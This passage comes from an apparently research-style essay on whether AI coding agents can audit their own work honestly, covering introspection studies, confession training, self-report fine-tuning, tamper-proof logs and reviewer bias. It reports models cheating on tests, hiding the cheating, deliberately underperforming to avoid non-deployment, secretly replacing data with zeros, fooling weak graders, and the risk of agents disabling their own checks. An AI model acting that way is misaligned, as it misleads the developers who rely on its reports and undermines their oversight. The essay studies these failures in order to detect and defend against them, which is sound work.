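The success rate depends on the setup. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), detection rose to 39.9% when the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), suppressing the internal direction linked to refusals raised detection in Gemma 3 27B from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Even then, the model both detected and named the concept in only 24.1% of trials. The study found that detecting a change and identifying it rely on largely separate mechanisms, so an agent might notice that something influenced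 it without being able to name it.

In another experiment, which is closer to asking about motives, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before that word, Claude sometimes said it had meant to write it. This suggests that Claude uses some trace of its earlier state to judge its intentions, and shows that a false trace can lead it to claim an intention it never had.

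Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detecting an injected concept shows real self-monitoring, because a model might merely notice that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these as injections. When they gave it a separate option for manipulated prompts, it performed close to chance. They conclude that current evidence is insufficient to show that models can introspect, but they do not claim that models cannot.

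A model can also contain information that it does not report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one they had changed. Early in the model's training, a simple classifier reading its activations found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model scored 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of training, the model scored 89.6%, but this fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change at a different layer. Because a simple classifier can find the altered sentence, a model that succeeds at this task may still be unable to explain its other computations.

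In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behavior, but the model did not report it more often than in matched control trials, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether models can describe their tradeoffs. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on example choices by 100 invented characters, each of whom chose between items of one kind. One character, for instance, chose between condos based on five attributes, including ceiling height and floor area. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight and never included the weights in the examples. They then estimated the weights each model used in new choices and, in separate conversations, asked it how heavily it weighted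 each attribute.

The stated and actual weights had correlations of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the stated weights accounted for only 25% to 29% of the variation in the actual ones. The same models without the training could not guess the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense does not explain the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75. If coding agents are similar, an agent's statement that speed mattered twice as much as memory use is some evidence about its priorities, but the ratio is unreliable.

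These models are now old, and they learned their preferences from many examples, whereas a coding agent's choice between two approaches may depend on something it read a minute earlier. Plunkett and colleagues also do not claim that the models observed their decisions as they made them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that the evidence is mixed on whether models have special access to their own states. It notes a similar problem in people, who in classic psychology experiments confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

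### Reasons that help without being the real ones

A developer may not need to know the agent's true motive. Even an invented reason can commit the agent to a claim about the code, and having to write one might help it choose better.

A reason, like a prediction, commits the agent to something only if it is specific enough to turn out wrong. The developer can check a reason such as "The old limit made the test fail at random on slow machines." If the test passes 50 times out of 50 on a slow machine under the old limit, the developer can reject the edit, whatever the agent's motive was.

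There is some evidence that an agent's stated reasons help reviewers even when those reasons may be incomplete. Baker and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, argued that a chain of thought can be highly informative for monitoring without being fully faithful. In the Epistemic Agent experiment, the reasons exposed cheating only because the agents admitted it, and the results for Astra suggest that some models could withhold such admissions. The experiment did not test whether checkable reasons help developers reject bad changes.

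The evidence that writing improves the choice is weaker. Lanham and colleagues, also cited by Young, shortened models' chains of thought or inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the models' answers varied by task, so written reasoning sometimes affects the result. But reasons that an agent adds after settling on an approach cannot have influenced that choice.

Mehta and Datta tested something closer to a pre-commitment record. At the third step, they told the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. For comparison, they added neutral text of the same length in some runs and nothing in others:

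| Text added | Variation in number of steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with neutral text. It also reduced variation by 15% compared with adding nothing, but that difference could be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy did not improve, so committing may make an agent more consistent without making it more accurate. Mehta and Datta advise against routine use of the prompt because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation. The agents answered factual questions and did not have to justify their strategy, so the effect of writing reasons for a code change is still unknown.

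Sometimes a developer needs to know the agent's motive, for instance if they suspect that it raises time limits to hide slow code. They can then borrow the design of the hint tests and restart the agent several times from just before the edit, half the time with its slow code and half with a faster version. If the agent raises the limit only when the code is slow, random failures are probably not the real reason. The test would show how the agent tends to behave in that situation, but it could not prove what caused the original edit.

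## Can a model be trained to audit itself honestly?

If training has taught an agent that convincing reports earn approval, a better audit form may not be enough to make it honest. Researchers have tried changing the training instead, mainly through OpenAI's confessions and a less resource-intensive method called self-report fine-tuning.

Smyth and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, the person or program grading a run often gives it a single score. That score therefore rewards both the work and the model's report on it.

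Suppose an agent cannot fix a bug but writes a patch that looks right. The grader gives 1 point to a patch it judges to be working and 0 to one it judges to be broken. It overlooks the fault 40% of the time when the agent's report claims success, but never when the report admits the fault. Claiming success then earns 0.4 points on average and admitting the fault earns 0, so training favors the false claim even though nobody wanted it.

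Smyth and colleagues cite a possible case, OpenAI's o3 model, which made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI attributed this to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. Yang and colleagues add that honest reporting is harder to measure than correct code, and that a confident closing message can mislead models acting as graders.

### A separate reward for the report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) summarises a paper by Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. Their method works as follows:

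1. The model answers the user as usual, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession, which is a separate report on that answer.
3. In the confession, the model lists every explicit or implicit objective the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.
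4. Another grader scores only the confession, for a complete list, an accurate assessment and full coverage of the uncertainties.
5. Training applies this score to the confession alone. It never raises or lowers the score for the answer.

Under this scheme, the agent with the broken patch keeps whatever reward the patch earned and can also earn a full score for admitting that the patch is broken. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still keep the proceeds. Confessions therefore don't discourage misbehavior, and OpenAI presents them only as a way to find it.

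In OpenAI's example, a user requests a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the sentence's actual length, which can fool a grader that counts poorly. In its confession, the model marks the word-count objective as not met and explains that the labels are wrong.

A confession resembles a self-audit, but the model writes its list of objectives after it has finished the work, so it could leave out an objective it failed to meet. The grader is supposed to penalise gaps in the list. A pre-commitment record would make gaps easier to penalise, because part of the list would exist before the work began. Confessions also cover only the model's last answer, whereas a self-audit has to cover a whole session, which may contain a hundred tool calls.

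### What confession training changed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess, then tested it on tasks unlike those in its training. The researchers designed these tests to provoke bad behavior, such as breaking instructions, cheating a grader, inventing facts, or secretly pursuing a different goal. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time.

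OpenAI defines the 4.4% figure as a share of all responses, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of violations that the model concealed or missed therefore depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of its responses, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

A model can also confess to something it did not do. Barak and colleagues used a newer version of the training and found that it made little difference when the model had not misbehaved. Even before training, the model in these cases usually denied misbehaving or did not raise the subject, and both were correct.

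Training had a larger effect when the model had misbehaved. Before training, the model more often wrote that it was unsure whether the bad behavior had happened. After training, it more often named the objective it had failed to meet and the behavior responsible. The model may have become more honest, but it may also have learned to check its answers more thoroughly. Either is useful to a developer, but only greater honesty would help when an agent knows about a fault and has a reason to hide it. To tell which happened, researchers would need situations in which the model lies in its confession before training.

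Results improved with training on most tests but appeared to get worse on one. In that test, researchers told the model that they would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. Barak and colleagues read the self-audits that appeared to fail and found that in most, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay under the limit. They call these cases borderline. A supervisor might judge them more harshly, because an agent that fails on purpose is a very different problem from one that makes mistakes.

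In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the grader counted badly. During training, the model learned to fool the grader with false labels like those in the letter, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it admitted nearly every failure to meet the word counts. A comparison run in which the model learned the same trick without being rewarded for confessing would show how much of that improvement came from the confession training.

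The most important limit is that a model cannot confess to a mistake it has not detected. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or errors the model did not recognise. A coding agent that misreads its test output and reports that the tests passed would probably repeat the error in its confession. The researchers also warn that their training was small-scale, and that a model might answer honestly about the topics in the form but never report a problem the form omits.

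Barak and colleagues see confessions as an addition to reading a model's chain of thought. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although in some tests the confession helped. However, confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought, which could become important if future models' reasoning is harder to read.

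### When honesty pays

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that can fool the grader of its answers usually won't fool the grader of its confessions, even though it might be able to, because honesty is the easier way to score well on a confession. They imagine a programming task where the model has a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating is the better strategy for the answer. But once the model has cheated, it can easily prove that it did by pointing to the trick.

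Let *p* be the chance that the grader accepts a true admission and *q* the chance that it accepts a false denial. If an accepted confession earns 1 point and a rejected one earns nothing, honesty is the better strategy when

$$p > q$$

Honesty can be the better strategy even when the grader is easy to fool. In their example, the grader accepts half of all false denials, so the model does better by being honest as long as the grader accepts more than half of true admissions. For an obvious trick, such as a program that returns a stored answer for one test, *p* should be close to 1.

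The argument is weaker for subtle faults. Suppose an agent has changed a speed test to make its own code look faster, and explaining the change takes a page of technical detail. A grader that misses the change might accept a denial 98% of the time (*q* = 0.98) but accept an admission only 90% of the time (*p* = 0.90), because it sometimes misunderstands the explanation. Training would then favor the denial. The agent could also appear candid by confessing to a minor fault instead, such as a badly named variable.

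A developer could offer a bonus *b* for admitting something serious. Honesty would again score higher if 0.90 × (1 + *b*) were more than 0.98, which requires a bonus of about 9%. But a large bonus would encourage agents to invent faults. An agent that had done nothing wrong would earn 1 point for an honest report, assuming the grader always accepted it. With a 100% bonus, the agent would do better by inventing a serious fault whenever the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the false admission. The grader therefore needs to require evidence for admissions as well as denials.

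Models sometimes make false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations. The model falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model with no planted misbehavior still gave a specific and alarming confession, and its details depended largely on how the question was worded.

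Training against an imperfect grader could also teach a model where the grader is weak. FaithDetector, the automatic checker that Yang and colleagues built, misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. If it graded confessions, *q* would be roughly 0.13 on average, and honesty would look like the better strategy by a wide margin. But if the misses are concentrated in one kind of claim, *q* could be close to 1 for that kind, and training might push the agent towards making such claims.

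The separation of rewards can also fail once people use the model. A developer who reads a confession will reject the faulty patch. If the company later trains the model on which patches users accepted, the confession will again lower the reward for the work, as in the first example. To prevent this, the company would have to exclude from training any user decision that followed a confession. It is an open question whether a model might also confess less simply because it can foresee the rejection.

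### Learning to admit wrong answers

Self-report fine-tuning uses no grader and takes far less training. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 high-school questions. The model gave the right answer in half of the conversations and a false one in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. The training covered both replies, so the model learned to give false answers as well as to admit them.

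Li and colleagues then tested it on four much longer tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns. In each, the system prompt gave the model a goal and told it to keep that goal secret. For example, while booking travel for a conference, the model had to choose only American Airlines flights even though they were far more expensive. After the task, an interrogator asked the model whether it had any hidden goals.

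| Measure | GPT-4.1 | After self-report fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of hidden goals (F1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the goal revealed under further questioning | 0% | 28% to 100%, depending on the task |
| Obedience to the system prompt when the user contradicts it | 72% | 61% |

When the trained model had no hidden goal, it reported having one 0% to 1% of the time. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much even when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to use.

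These effects are large for such simple training, but they show less about self-audits than they seem to. The model revealed what the system prompt had told it to do, and its answer counted as correct whether or not it had followed those instructions, whereas a self-audit has to describe what the agent did. The goals were also written in the model's context, and an agent might be unable to describe a bad habit it had picked up in training.

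The last row of the table suggests another explanation for some of the admissions. The system prompt ordered the model to keep the goal secret, so a model that obeyed system prompts less often would reveal more secrets without being more honest. Li and colleagues think reduced obedience contributed to the results but was probably not the main cause.

When they trained the model only to admit false answers that someone else had put in the conversation, most of the benefit disappeared. They also tried difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to admit these errors, which it believed were correct answers, had little effect on its honesty elsewhere, while training it to report its beliefs, even false ones, worked much better. The method seems to make models more willing to report what they believe, so like confessions, it would not reveal a mistake the agent has not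 noticed.

Training a model to give false answers can make it less accurate. Li and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy on three difficult benchmarks, provided they prompted the model to reason step by step. But *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, a follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, found a large one on simpler factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly. The model trained with the original method got 43% of them wrong, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

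Chaurasia and colleagues tried to fix this by training on GPT-4.1's own mistakes instead of false answers supplied from outside. The error rate dropped to 11%, but most of the gain in honesty disappeared too. In one test, the system prompt told the model to conceal its mistakes. The version trained on supplied answers confessed 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. For the version trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points, about the same as for the untrained model. The researchers could not establish why and call the attempt a negative result. All of this work used a single model, and two of the three researchers also worked on the original method.

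Li and colleagues conclude that self-report fine-tuning is suitable only for auditing, not for the model that does the work. A developer could leave the working agent unchanged and have a trained copy answer questions about its transcript. They tried this and found that the copy detected hidden goals slightly less well, revealed fewer details, and was easier to mislead with a cover story.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes a similar division within one model. It puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model works. Training the reporter therefore cannot change the main model's behavior, whereas confessions and self-report fine-tuning alter the weights the model uses for its tasks. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* moves the report earlier by training agents to call a reporting tool as they act deceptively. For a coding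 agent, that call would appear in the action log.

### Asking without training

Most developers cannot retrain the models they use, but they can ask for a report. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested such reports with three Claude 5.5 models on ImpossibleBench, the unsolvable programming tasks from the Epistemic Agent experiment. The models cheated 55 times, always by adding code to satisfy the faulty test. Sonnet and Opus did not mention any of their 52 cheats in the messages they wrote while working. Ghosh then asked each model for a final report covering what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know, and the models disclosed all 55 cheats.

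So an ordinary question was enough, without any confession training. But the cheating was blatant, all three models came from one company, and Ghosh worked alone. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), nearly all the agents that cheated knew they were cheating, but what they told the user varied widely by model.

A general request for a report may not always be enough. Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it was supposed to run, secretly replaced some of the data with zeros, and let the run appear successful. It disclosed this only when asked directly whether it had done the work as instructed.

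A model can also fail to report a problem when the form has a space for it. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave 100 invented logs to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each log, a database query had never returned its results, and the log ended with a question that the model could not answer without them. Rocchia asked for an answer followed by a structured record, which had to list unresolved items or declare that there were none. In two runs, the model declared that nothing was unresolved in 71 and 70 of the 100 records.

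The model could spot the missing results. When Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs he checked. But in the second run, the records added no information about the missing query beyond what was in the answers. All 30 records that mentioned the query came with answers that also mentioned it, and the 70 answers that omitted it came with records that omitted it too.

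These results call for caution because Rocchia designed the record format himself, used a model to judge most of the text, and had GPT-5.6 Sol report on logs of work it had not done. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the answer and the record in one go, so the record may just repeat the answer.

OpenAI's confessions differ from Rocchia's record in several ways, any of which might matter:

| | Trained confession | Rocchia's record | Self-audit against a pre-commitment record |
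|---|---|---|---|
| When the model writes it | After the answer, on request | Together with the answer | After the work, at the closing checkpoint |
| Reward for honesty | Yes, separate from the answer | None | None |
| Who decides what it covers | The model, after answering | The model, within a fixed format | The agent before it starts, with the developer's approval |
| Who can use it | Companies that train models | Any developer | Any developer |

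A developer can copy the timing without training by asking for the self-audit in a separate message after the work is finished. Ghosh got his reports this way, though he did not test whether the timing was what made them honest.

Researchers could test what confession training adds by having the same model complete the same self-audit with and without it after real coding sessions, then comparing both audits with the action log. The sessions would need to include faults that the model without confession training knows about but leaves out of its audit, because otherwise the training would have no dishonesty to correct.

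## What has to be checked by someone other than the agent?

Even an honest agent cannot report a mistake it has not noticed. A developer therefore needs checks whose results do not depend on the agent's account of its work. Some take milliseconds and others take hours of a person's time, so each entry in the two records should go to the fastest checker that can settle it.

### Dividing up the entries

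The invented search task, in which the agent broke its promise about the database schema, gives an example for each kind of checker:

| Checker | What it can settle | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness | Files touched, commands run, time of writing | The agent edited `db/schema.sql` | Whether the edit was a good idea |
| Tests and measurements | Performance and behavior | Memory use grew by 340 MB | Conditions that nobody tested |
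| A second model reading the log | Claims that take some interpretation | "Tests pass" refers only to the unit tests | Whether the cost was worth paying |
| A person | Whether a tradeoff was acceptable | The small machines can or cannot spare 340 MB | Details buried in a long log |

The harness can fill in part of the self-audit without the agent. If the agent marks its "no schema change" commitment as kept but Git lists the schema file among the changes, a script can correct the mark.

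Test results need an independent check, because the agent chooses which tests to run and may be able to edit them. The developer's own script should therefore rerun the agreed tests in a fresh copy of the project, using the test files from before the session.

A second model is useful when a check depends on meaning that a script cannot follow, such as whether a vague claim matches anything in the log. FaithDetector does this fairly well, but the lenient judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used shows how badly a weaker model can judge. The person should get the results of all these checks so they can spend their time deciding whether the tradeoff was acceptable.

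### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

All of these checks compare the agent's account with the log or the original pre-commitment record. If the agent can alter either one, it can make a false account match. Even without intending to deceive, an agent told to tidy up a project might delete a folder of logs as clutter, or "correct" an old prediction that now looks wrong.

Coding agents often run commands under the developer's own user account. If the harness runs under the same account, a shell command from the agent can overwrite anything the harness can write, including the log. Blocking the agent's file-editing tool does not prevent this. The harness needs to send each entry, as it occurs, to a place the agent cannot change, such as a server the agent has no password for. The opening record, the tests and the settings that switch hooks on also need to be kept where the agent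 cannot change them, since an agent that can edit those settings can turn off its own checks.

A cheaper measure reveals tampering but does not prevent it. A hash function turns any text into a short string that changes completely if the text changes at all. For each log entry *e<sub>i</sub>*, the harness can compute

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means that the previous hash and the new entry are joined together. Changing entry 58 of 80 then changes its hash and the 22 that follow. But an agent that can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every hash, so someone has to keep the latest one elsewhere.

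Git links commits in a similar way, but an agent can rewrite the history on its own machine and put any date on a commit. The harness can guard against both by sending the opening record to a server that rejects rewritten history and logs when the record arrived.

A protected log can still be false if the agent wrote it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people use Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, to order a pizza. The interface's log included text describing each action. For one participant, it listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. A log should therefore distinguish the lines the harness recorded from the agent's descriptions.

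### Checking commands before they run

Fixed rules can catch some errors before an action takes effect. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) presents a checker for shell commands that does not call a language model. It checks whether the shell can parse the command, whether the program exists on the machine, and whether the program's help text lists the options used.

Althoubi tested it on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. One fifth were valid commands from a collection written by people. The rest were altered versions with a nonexistent program, broken syntax or an invented option.

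| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists and syntax is valid | 50.0% | 0% |
| Both of these, plus options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, skipping ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The full check typically takes under 3 milliseconds once the checker has read a tool's help text. All 198 false alarms were about real options that the checker had failed to find in that text. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when its syntax is broken or its program is missing, and warning about unknown options.

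Warnings would probably be correct much less often in real use than in this test, where four in five commands were invalid. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, then in 1,000 commands the full checker would catch 19 of the 20 invalid ones but also flag 98 valid ones, so only about one warning in six would be correct. Althoubi also tried 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all were valid. That is too few to estimate an error rate, but it suggests that invalid commands may be uncommon.

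The bigger limitation is that the checker passes harmful commands if they are valid. The earlier `sed` command, which disabled a line in a test file, would pass because its syntax is correct and its program and option exist. The checker also has no access to the agent's plan, so it cannot detect whether a command breaks a promise. Althoubi designed the checker for agents that make mistakes, and recommends an isolated environment for agents that might try to get around it.

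*Look Before You Leap* also covers an error that a self-audit would never include. An agent may ask to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file whose lines have shifted since the agent read it. The edit overwrites the wrong lines without an error message, so the agent has no reason to report a problem. When Althoubi shifted files by one line, edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of them. Edits that quoted the exact code to be replaced either worked or failed with an error, as long as the software did not choose among multiple matches.

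### What human reviewers miss

In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better display helps people find an agent's errors. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers from Magentic-UI, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. They saw four answers in the ordinary display of steps and screenshots, and the other four in a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement.

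| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time on wrong answers that people caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants made 48 judgments with each display, so the gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display helped them find errors faster, but they apparently did not find more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. With only 12 participants, the true rise in confidence could be anything from almost nothing to very large. Participants could look up the answers themselves, which may have hidden some of the new display's benefit.

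The check marks may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met received a green mark. A self-audit with a column of commitments marked "kept" could mislead a developer in the same way. Using one color for marks the harness has confirmed and another for marks based on the agent's own report might reduce this risk, though the study did not test it.

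A sensible plan can also reassure people when the result is wrong. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The Texas course likewise warns that people accept a result because they liked the plan.

But some judgments belong to people. Participants' ideas of a correct result changed as they worked, and one noticed an error but considered it acceptable, a decision nobody else could have made for them. In the search example, the developer should decide whether 340 MB is too much, but should not have to dig through the log to find the figure.

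### Reviewers that resemble the agent

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that an agent reviews its own work more leniently when asked to check it in the same conversation. They compared how models rated an action from their own earlier turn with how they rated the same action when a user presented it in a new conversation.

When models rated code patches in a new conversation, their ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a follow-up turn and to 0.89 when it wrote the patch and the rating in the same message, mainly because models rated broken patches more highly. In another test, where the agent had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code's comments, one of these settings made a model five times as likely to approve the resulting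 patch.

Telling a model that it had written the patch did not cause the bias by itself, and more reasoning did not reliably remove it. The bias was strongest when the model had actually just produced the action. A developer who tests a reviewer only on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own work.

Self-audits and OpenAI's confessions are both written in the conditions that produced this leniency. Moving the review to a new conversation is an easy improvement but does not guarantee a good review. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, separate copies of three models did little better than guessing when they judged finished patches for harder tasks.

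A copy of the agent in a new conversation may still favor the agent's work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside models ranked them. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

This preference sometimes extends to related models. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families. Some older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B judged its own answers more harshly. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared each judge with judges from other families. Gemma and Llama judges favored smaller models from their own family by about 3.8 and 2.6 percentage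 points, while a Qwen judge was about 2.8 points harsher on a related model.

Choosing a reviewing model from another company is sensible but may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models that work similarly to themselves. A judge may also give a model a high score because its work is good, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge's scores with separate reference judgments. A developer can similarly have a person check a sample of audits and see which reviewing model agrees with that person most often. Most of these studies concern the quality of written answers, so the bias may be smaller when the reviewer only has to find a log entry that supports a claim.

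How well a reviewer can check the work also depends on what the reviewer reads. In the CTXGAP experiment, a reader with only the agent's reports could answer far fewer questions about the work than a reader with the full record. A model from another company would have the same difficulty if it saw only the report, because a report can leave things out or make false claims and still look consistent.

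### Firms that report their own violations

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has encouraged self-reporting by waiving the punitive part of a fine when a firm finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly, corrects it and meets several other conditions.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations that firms disclosed under this policy with violations that the EPA found through its usual enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17.0% of the others. One EPA newsletter highlighted 600 disclosed violations, 511 of which concerned a telephone company's failure to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Disclosed violations also tended to carry smaller fines, even before the policy reduced them.

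Firms may have hidden their worst violations, but they also had little reason to disclose them under the policy, which excluded violations that caused serious harm. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations with 551 that did not, and likewise found that firms tended to use the policy to disclose reporting failures.

Self-reporting can still be useful. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators moved enforcement away from firms that reported themselves, and that those firms' compliance and environmental performance improved. An earlier version from 2008 measured accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from leaking tanks, at facilities covered by the US Clean Air Act. Facilities that disclosed violations had fewer such releases afterwards. The evidence was strong for facilities with clean records,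 but the study found no such improvement among those with a history of violations.

For coding agents, this suggests reducing checks only for kinds of work where earlier self-audits have matched the log, not just because a self-audit exists. Toffel and Short argue that a signal separates good performers from bad ones only if the bad ones find it not worth faking. A firm that discloses a violation pays for an audit system and risks attracting attention, whereas an agent writes a self-audit because the developer requires it.

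Agents may not share firms' habit of admitting mainly minor faults. The Claude models that Ghosh tested admitted all their cheating when he asked for a report. Agents don't pay fines, but training may have taught them to avoid admitting faults that would lead users to reject their work, and serious faults are the most likely to lead to rejection.

### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Hiring an outside auditor does not solve the problem if the firm controls the auditor's job. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

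- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the usual system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had probably not taken all the readings. Plants paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees, less than the researchers estimated a proper audit would cost.

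The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not determine how much each contributed.

A coding agent can have similar control over its reviewer if it starts the reviewing agent itself, because it may then write the instructions, choose which files to share and decide what to do with the verdict. The harness should do these things instead, and a person should recheck a random sample of the verdicts. A reviewer whose budget is too small to read the log may be as uninformative as the underpaid auditors.

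The incentives are less similar. Auditors in Gujarat wanted future work and knew that engineers might repeat their measurements. A reviewing model has no business to lose, so random checks may not make it more careful, but the developer would still learn from them how often the model is wrong.

### Calculating how many violations get through

Suppose a self-audit admits a share *s* of all violations, such as broken commitments. Someone then checks a share *q* of the rest, and each check catches a violation with probability *d*, called its sensitivity. The share detected is

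$$D = s + (1 - s)\,q\,d$$

As an invented example, let *s* = 0.6, *q* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9. The detection rate is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 63.6%. The self-audit contributes 60 percentage points and the independent checks add 3.6. For a kind of violation the agent never admits, *s* is zero and the detection rate falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%.

The average can therefore look respectable while nearly all the serious violations get through. Suppose there are 100 violations, 10 of them serious, and the agent admits 60 of the minor ones and none of the serious ones:

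| Violations | Total | Admitted | Caught by checks, on average | Missed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90 | 60 | 2.7 | 27.3 |
| Serious | 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 3.6 | 36.4 |

Overall detection is still 63.6%, but the developer would usually find at most one in ten serious violations. Training the agent to admit more minor faults would raise the overall rate without improving detection of serious ones.

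Directing the checks at important commitments would help more. Suppose the self-audits mark 1,000 commitments as kept, including the 40 that the agent broke without admitting it. A hundred of them protect something important, such as customer data, and these include all 10 serious violations. Checking 100 commitments at random catches 3.6 violations on average. Checking the 100 important ones instead catches nine, all of them serious, and raises overall detection to 69%.

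This depends on recognizing the important commitments in advance, which a developer can do when approving the pre-commitment record. It does not cover harmful actions that no commitment mentions. To catch those, the checker needs the harness's list of changes outside the planned scope.

The value of *d* may also be too optimistic. A reviewer that resembles the agent may overlook the same things, so its sensitivity could be lowest for the violations the agent fails to report. If the reviewer catches only 30% of these, their detection rate falls from 9% to 3%.

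Some checks should remain random, because otherwise a developer cannot estimate *s*. The self-audits show how many violations the agent admitted but not how many it left out. From the self-audits alone, an agent that admitted 60 of 60 violations would look the same as one that admitted 60 of 100.
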